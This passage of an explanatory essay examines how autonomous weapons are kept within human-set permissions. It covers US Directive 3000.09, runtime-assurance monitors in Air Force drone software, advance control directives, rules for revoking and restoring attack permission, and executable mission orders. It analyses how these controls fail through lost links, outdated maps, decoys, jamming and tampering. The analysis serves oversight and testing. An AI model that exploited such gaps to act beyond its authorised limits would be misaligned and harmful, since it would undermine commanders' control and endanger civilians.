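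Training can also make officers too distrustful of software. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress. An officer who has learned to distrust software could also reject a correct warning that a hospital is next to the target. Test cases should therefore include correct warnings as well as false identifications, and a force should count it as a failure when a reviewer overrides a correct warning without a good reason.

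## Checks inside autonomous weapons: US policy, products and proposals

In the Canadian design, people confirm each step while a crew watches the target. When a weapon selects and attacks targets out of radio contact, nobody can confirm the steps during the attack, so people have to set its permissions before launch. Software on the weapon then has to check that it stays within them.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy rocket launchers behind enemy lines. At 09:00 she can decide which kinds of vehicle it may attack, in which valley and until when. She can't know that at 11:40 it will find a launcher parked beside a farmhouse. With a crew and an authority pathway, someone would look at both before approving the strike. Without them, the drone's sensors and software identify the target, and the risk to civilians depends heavily on how well the planners chose the valley.

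Withdrawing permission also becomes harder. A tasking authority can refuse a crew's second request, but she can't recall a drone that has lost its link, so she has to rely on a limit she set earlier, such as an expiry time.

Many autonomous systems keep some contact with people. A person who must initiate each action is "in the loop", and one who watches and can intervene is "on the loop". An operator on the loop could still save the farmhouse if the link worked and she noticed the building in time.

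### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator (quoted in Devitt 2023, *Meaningful Human Command*).

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area, the kinds of target and the time limit. The directive therefore doesn't always require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does.

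The approval process suggests that the directive doesn't ban attacks that no person has individually approved. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects, not people.

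Four of the directive's requirements bear on checks inside the weapon:

- Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and within other relevant limits.
- If the weapon can't do so, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.
- The interface must make clear to a trained operator which actions are theirs and which are the system's, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
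- Designers must include appropriate protection against tampering and cyber-attack.

The second requirement works like an interlock. If the launcher drives out of the valley, the drone must break off the attack or ask an operator. If it has lost its link to the operator, it must break off. But losing the link doesn't by itself require the drone to stop. It may carry on if it can stay within its limits, and a farmhouse in the valley doesn't change that unless someone has written a limit to protect it.

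The directive separately requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander therefore needed good reason to think that an attack within the drone's limits would be lawful. Showing that the drone stayed in the valley isn't enough to defend the strike.

The directive's scope also leaves gaps. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones, and systems that aren't weapons. Software that only proposes targets for officers to approve probably falls outside it, even if the officers approve each target in seconds.

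### The directive in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and have it reviewed every year. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* reported that no public evidence showed whether the update had happened. Outsiders therefore still have to rely on the 2023 text.

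Some of the debate about the update concerns definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the American definitions instead of replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a larger change, in which software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap for some targeting software.

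Congress has also considered putting parts of the directive into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill also refers to human judgment but doesn't explain what that would involve. It had not become law when NOTUS described it. If Congress enacted it, the department could no longer drop those rules by issuing a new directive.

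The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The document describes current practice as having a human in the loop, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

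A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the department's practice, which it could change without breaching the 2023 directive.

### What the Air Force's new software has shown

The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters to gather information, jam enemy systems and carry out strikes. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with a Cambridge University forum, wrote two posts for the Lieber Institute on how the aircraft's makers treat the law of war. The second is *Compliance by Design II* (2026).

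Mako found several features that could help lawyers review these aircraft: supervision by an operator, screens that explain the software's recommendations, logs, and "runtime assurance", in which separate monitors check the main software while it runs. If the main software is about to leave the range of behaviour that engineers have tested, the monitors can restrict it, switch to a simpler mode or return control to a person. Shield AI, an American company, uses several such monitors in its Hivemind software.

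These monitors are the closest thing in the two posts to a check inside the weapon, but they can enforce only limits that engineers can define and sensors can measure. A monitor could fairly reliably keep an aircraft out of a prohibited area, but it would need information about who is inside a farmhouse to keep the aircraft from attacking one full of people. Mako himself warns against assuming consistent compliance.

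Sidekick, software from the American company Collins Aerospace, illustrates how much is publicly known about such products. In February 2026 it flew a General Atomics YFQ-42A for four hours while an operator on the ground gave it high-level commands. It exchanged data with the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of standard interfaces that the Air Force owns, which let the service run different companies' software on different aircraft.

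| Kind of statement | Sidekick and the architecture |
|---|---|
| Functions reported from the flight | Sidekick carried out an operator's commands for four hours; the architecture carried data between the software and the aircraft |
| Descriptions of the design | The operator can intervene at any time; Sidekick acts only within the operator's intent; the screen combines sensor data with recommendations |
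| Legal benefits that Mako infers | The design lets a commander apply distinction and proportionality; the test records can support a legal review |

The first row is good evidence that the software can fly the aircraft and take orders. The second row describes how the product should work, but Mako gives no figures for how quickly an operator could stop a wrong action or how often operators noticed one. The third row depends on the second. Mako mentions no target, weapon release or simulated civilians in his account of the flight, so we can't tell from it whether Sidekick helps anyone judge a strike. He also doesn't say what Sidekick would do if the operator's link failed.

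The standard interfaces can make a new product easier to review if every company's software produces records in a comparable form. But Mako notes that much of the code is proprietary, which limits what the government can inspect, and that frequent software updates make it hard to keep the records current.

Swapping software could also leave the new program with outdated permissions. In another February test, a YFQ-44A Fury switched in flight between Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice platform. Suppose an operator withdraws permission to attack a truck while one program is in control, and the other takes over a minute later. The second program must receive the withdrawal too, or it might treat the truck as a permitted target. The safest rule would be to cancel all permissions to attack whenever the software is switched and require the operator to grant them again.

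### Advance control directives

Sidekick's design assumes that an operator can intervene. For situations where nobody can, Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive", which would record what a commander authorises a system to do in those situations. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, which records the treatments a patient would want once they are unable to decide.

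Devitt discusses systems that work at a pace unsuited to human attention. Some, such as automatic cyber defences, act too fast for anyone to follow. Others, such as underwater vehicles on long patrols, do so little that the people watching lose concentration. She proposes that planners use simulation to slow a fast system down and examine each decision, or to speed a slow one up until they can see a pattern in its behaviour.

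The commander would work through many scenarios with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. The resulting document would include:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses, and the conditions it can work in;
- the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions;
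- safety procedures and the records the system must keep.

During the mission, the software would compare its situation with the scenarios in the directive and act within the limits set there. It would give the commander its records once contact resumed.

This could improve on a time and area limit alone. In simulation, the commander might well see a launcher beside a farmhouse and add a rule against attacking within 200 metres of a building. But she would be less likely to foresee a launcher beside a broken-down bus carrying refugees.

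Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, don't affect the outcomes that matter, since patients' conditions change quickly and prior conversations rarely cover what actually happens. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't depart from what the commander authorised. Her first point is a good argument for narrow missions, but the second helps only while the instructions still fit the situation, because the machine would carry out an outdated instruction that a doctor could question.

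Another difference is that patients make these decisions about their own bodies, whereas the civilians in the valley have agreed to nothing. Devitt points out that commanders take risks too, including legal responsibility and lasting psychological harm from causing a wrongful death. These risks may make commanders more careful, but they don't give the civilians a say in the decision.

The most useful rule Devitt borrows from medicine is that consent depends on information. A patient misled by doctors hasn't validly consented, and in Devitt's view a commander given only selected facts can't be morally responsible for the directive they signed. Software could support informed consent before launch by recording which scenarios the commander saw and which known weaknesses the engineers disclosed.

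Devitt says her chapter only proposes a method. It leaves the legal requirements and operating limits to whoever deploys a particular weapon, so it contains no finished directive to test.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, asks a narrower question in his 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. If a weapon rightly loses permission to attack because its navigation fails or its view of the target deteriorates, what evidence does it need before that permission returns?

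Oktenli proposes that a weapon's permission to attack should end immediately when a required condition fails, but return only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these. If permission returned as soon as one reading improved, an enemy could exploit the rule by jamming on and off, and permission could switch on and off rapidly when a reading hovered around the threshold.

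The process has four parts:

1. Designers list the evidence required for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking.
2. They write separate rules for losing and regaining permission.
3. The software ties each permission to the evidence behind it, so a change in the target track, the navigation or the software version cancels the permission.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule with jamming, decoys and stale data, and plot which actions the weapon is allowed to take at each moment.

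In the earlier example of the man in the grey jacket, the third part would have cancelled permission to attack as soon as he entered the market.

To illustrate the recovery rule with invented numbers, suppose an enemy jams a drone's navigation for seven seconds out of every ten. If permission returned in each three-second gap, the drone would be allowed to attack on unreliable evidence for 18 seconds a minute. A rule requiring 20 clean seconds in a row would withhold permission for as long as this pattern of jamming continued.

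Under the stricter rule, the enemy can keep the drone from attacking by jamming for just one second in every 20. Oktenli anticipates the general objection that enemies will jam to create a safe area, and answers that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. The drone could still navigate, watch or return home, and it might still attack some kinds of target if other sensors confirmed them. This is a good answer where independent sensors exist, but without them the force must choose between missing some lawful targets and attacking on poor evidence.

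Oktenli wants the recovery time to vary by weapon. A short-range system defending troops against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, while a drone near civilians can usually wait. He reports no test of the idea, but testers could try it fairly easily in a simulator because its prediction about when permission should change is clear.

### An order written for people and machines

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which covers the whole order under which a machine acts. A planner writes a mission plan in the usual military format, then pairs a paragraph of the order with a rule that software can execute. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. When an officer approves the plan, the system records that officer as the person who set its scope.

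The preprint's example is a fictional operation in which an uncrewed aircraft searches for people in the mountains. Before launch, a central system sends four of the plan's rules to a dedicated chip on the aircraft and keeps two. The chip tests each manoeuvre and blocks any that would break a rule, whether or not the link to the central system works. When contact resumes, the aircraft sends back a record of what the chip allowed and blocked, and the central system checks it against the two rules it kept.

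The following paragraphs and rules are invented to show what such pairs might look like.

| Paragraph of the order | Rule on the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Search the north valley | Refuse any manoeuvre that leaves these map coordinates |
| Finish the search by 16:00 | After 16:00, refuse everything except the flight home |
| Avoid disturbing the village | Refuse to fly below 100 metres within 500 metres of the village |

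A lawyer can compare the two columns and ask, for example, why "avoid disturbing" became 100 metres.

Suppose the aircraft loses its link at 14:30. At 14:40 its camera detects a warm spot beyond the ridge, outside the valley. The chip prevents the aircraft from investigating and nobody can extend the search area, so if the warm spot is the missing climber, she has to wait.

At 14:50 the commander withdraws the mission's authority because a rescue helicopter needs the valley. The aircraft can't receive the message and keeps searching. If the link returns at 15:20, the withdrawal arrives and the chip stops the aircraft from acting under the plan, 30 minutes after the commander's decision. If the link never returns, the authority expires at 16:00, after 70 minutes. In general:

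**Time acting on withdrawn authority = reconnection or expiry, whichever comes first − withdrawal**

Planners can't control when the link returns, so only the expiry time guarantees that the authority will end. They could make it end after ten minutes without contact, but then this search would have stopped at 14:40. Someone may die if a search stops, while an extra hour of searching is usually harmless. With an armed drone near civilians, carrying on is often more dangerous than stopping.

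A weapon also needs a fallback for when its authority expires, since an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The invented rule lets the aircraft fly home, but a missile may have nowhere safe to go. If a missile launches 20 seconds before its authority expires and needs 40 seconds to reach the target, it will hit 20 seconds too late. A weapon's software should check that the engagement can *finish* in time, which is how Directive 3000.09 words its time limit.

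The preprint leaves the full application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. It proposes separate interlocks for designated officers, but their approvals could not reach the weapon if contact were lost. The weapon would then have to either hold its fire or rely on approvals given before launch, when nobody had seen the target.

The evidence is at an early stage. The preprint refers to simulation work, but its open questions include empirical validation and a formal model of possible attacks. It also lists defence use among its limits.

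### When the advance permission is wrong

All three proposals would help a machine stay within its permissions, but the permissions can become outdated. If a clinic opens in the valley an hour after launch, the drone's stored map won't show it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes rechecking whether a system's software still matches the reviewed version, and Oktenli proposes cancelling a permission when the software changes. Neither measure would detect a change in the valley. Planners can reduce the danger by giving the map its own expiry time, but the map could still become wrong before it expires.

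Sensors can also be consistently wrong. Devitt describes software that identifies cardboard decoys as an enemy truck with 95% confidence. Waiting for 20 seconds of clean readings doesn't help, because the cardboard gives a steady reading. A thermal camera might show that the "truck" has no warm engine, so a second kind of sensor would probably help more here than a longer wait. The preprint would have the interlock refuse data that fails a check of its origin or integrity. That check can catch an altered file, but a genuine recording of a cardboard truck would pass.

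Orders can also conflict. Prohibitions are fairly easy to combine, because the machine can obey them all. If one ally permits attacks on bridges and another forbids its aircraft to take part, the second ally's aircraft don't attack them. The preprint proposes recording such national restrictions in advance and having both allies' interlocks apply them.

Orders to act are harder, as they would be for the ethical governor. The rescue aircraft might have one instruction to stay with an injured climber until help arrives and another to leave the valley by 16:00. If help hasn't arrived by then, it can't obey both. Somebody has to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority, and planners are likely to miss some of these conflicts. Simulation could find many of them, which is a good reason to run Devitt's scenarios on the executable rules as well as show them to the commander.

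Finally, an enemy might tamper with the weapon or its messages. A dedicated chip and signed orders would make it harder to insert a false permission, and the preprint proposes cancelling the credentials of a captured device. But a device out of contact can't receive the cancellation, so expiry matters here too, and the device needs a clock that the enemy can't turn back. A signature also shows only who approved an order, so the chip would enforce a plan with the wrong coordinates if an officer had signed it.

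Testers could check for most of these failures without firing a weapon. Oktenli notes that a Pentagon manual already calls for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems against electronic attack and misleading inputs. Testers could cut a simulated drone's link, withdraw its authority, add a clinic that isn't on its map and place decoys in its path. They could then count how often it attacked after it should have stopped and how often it refused a lawful attack.
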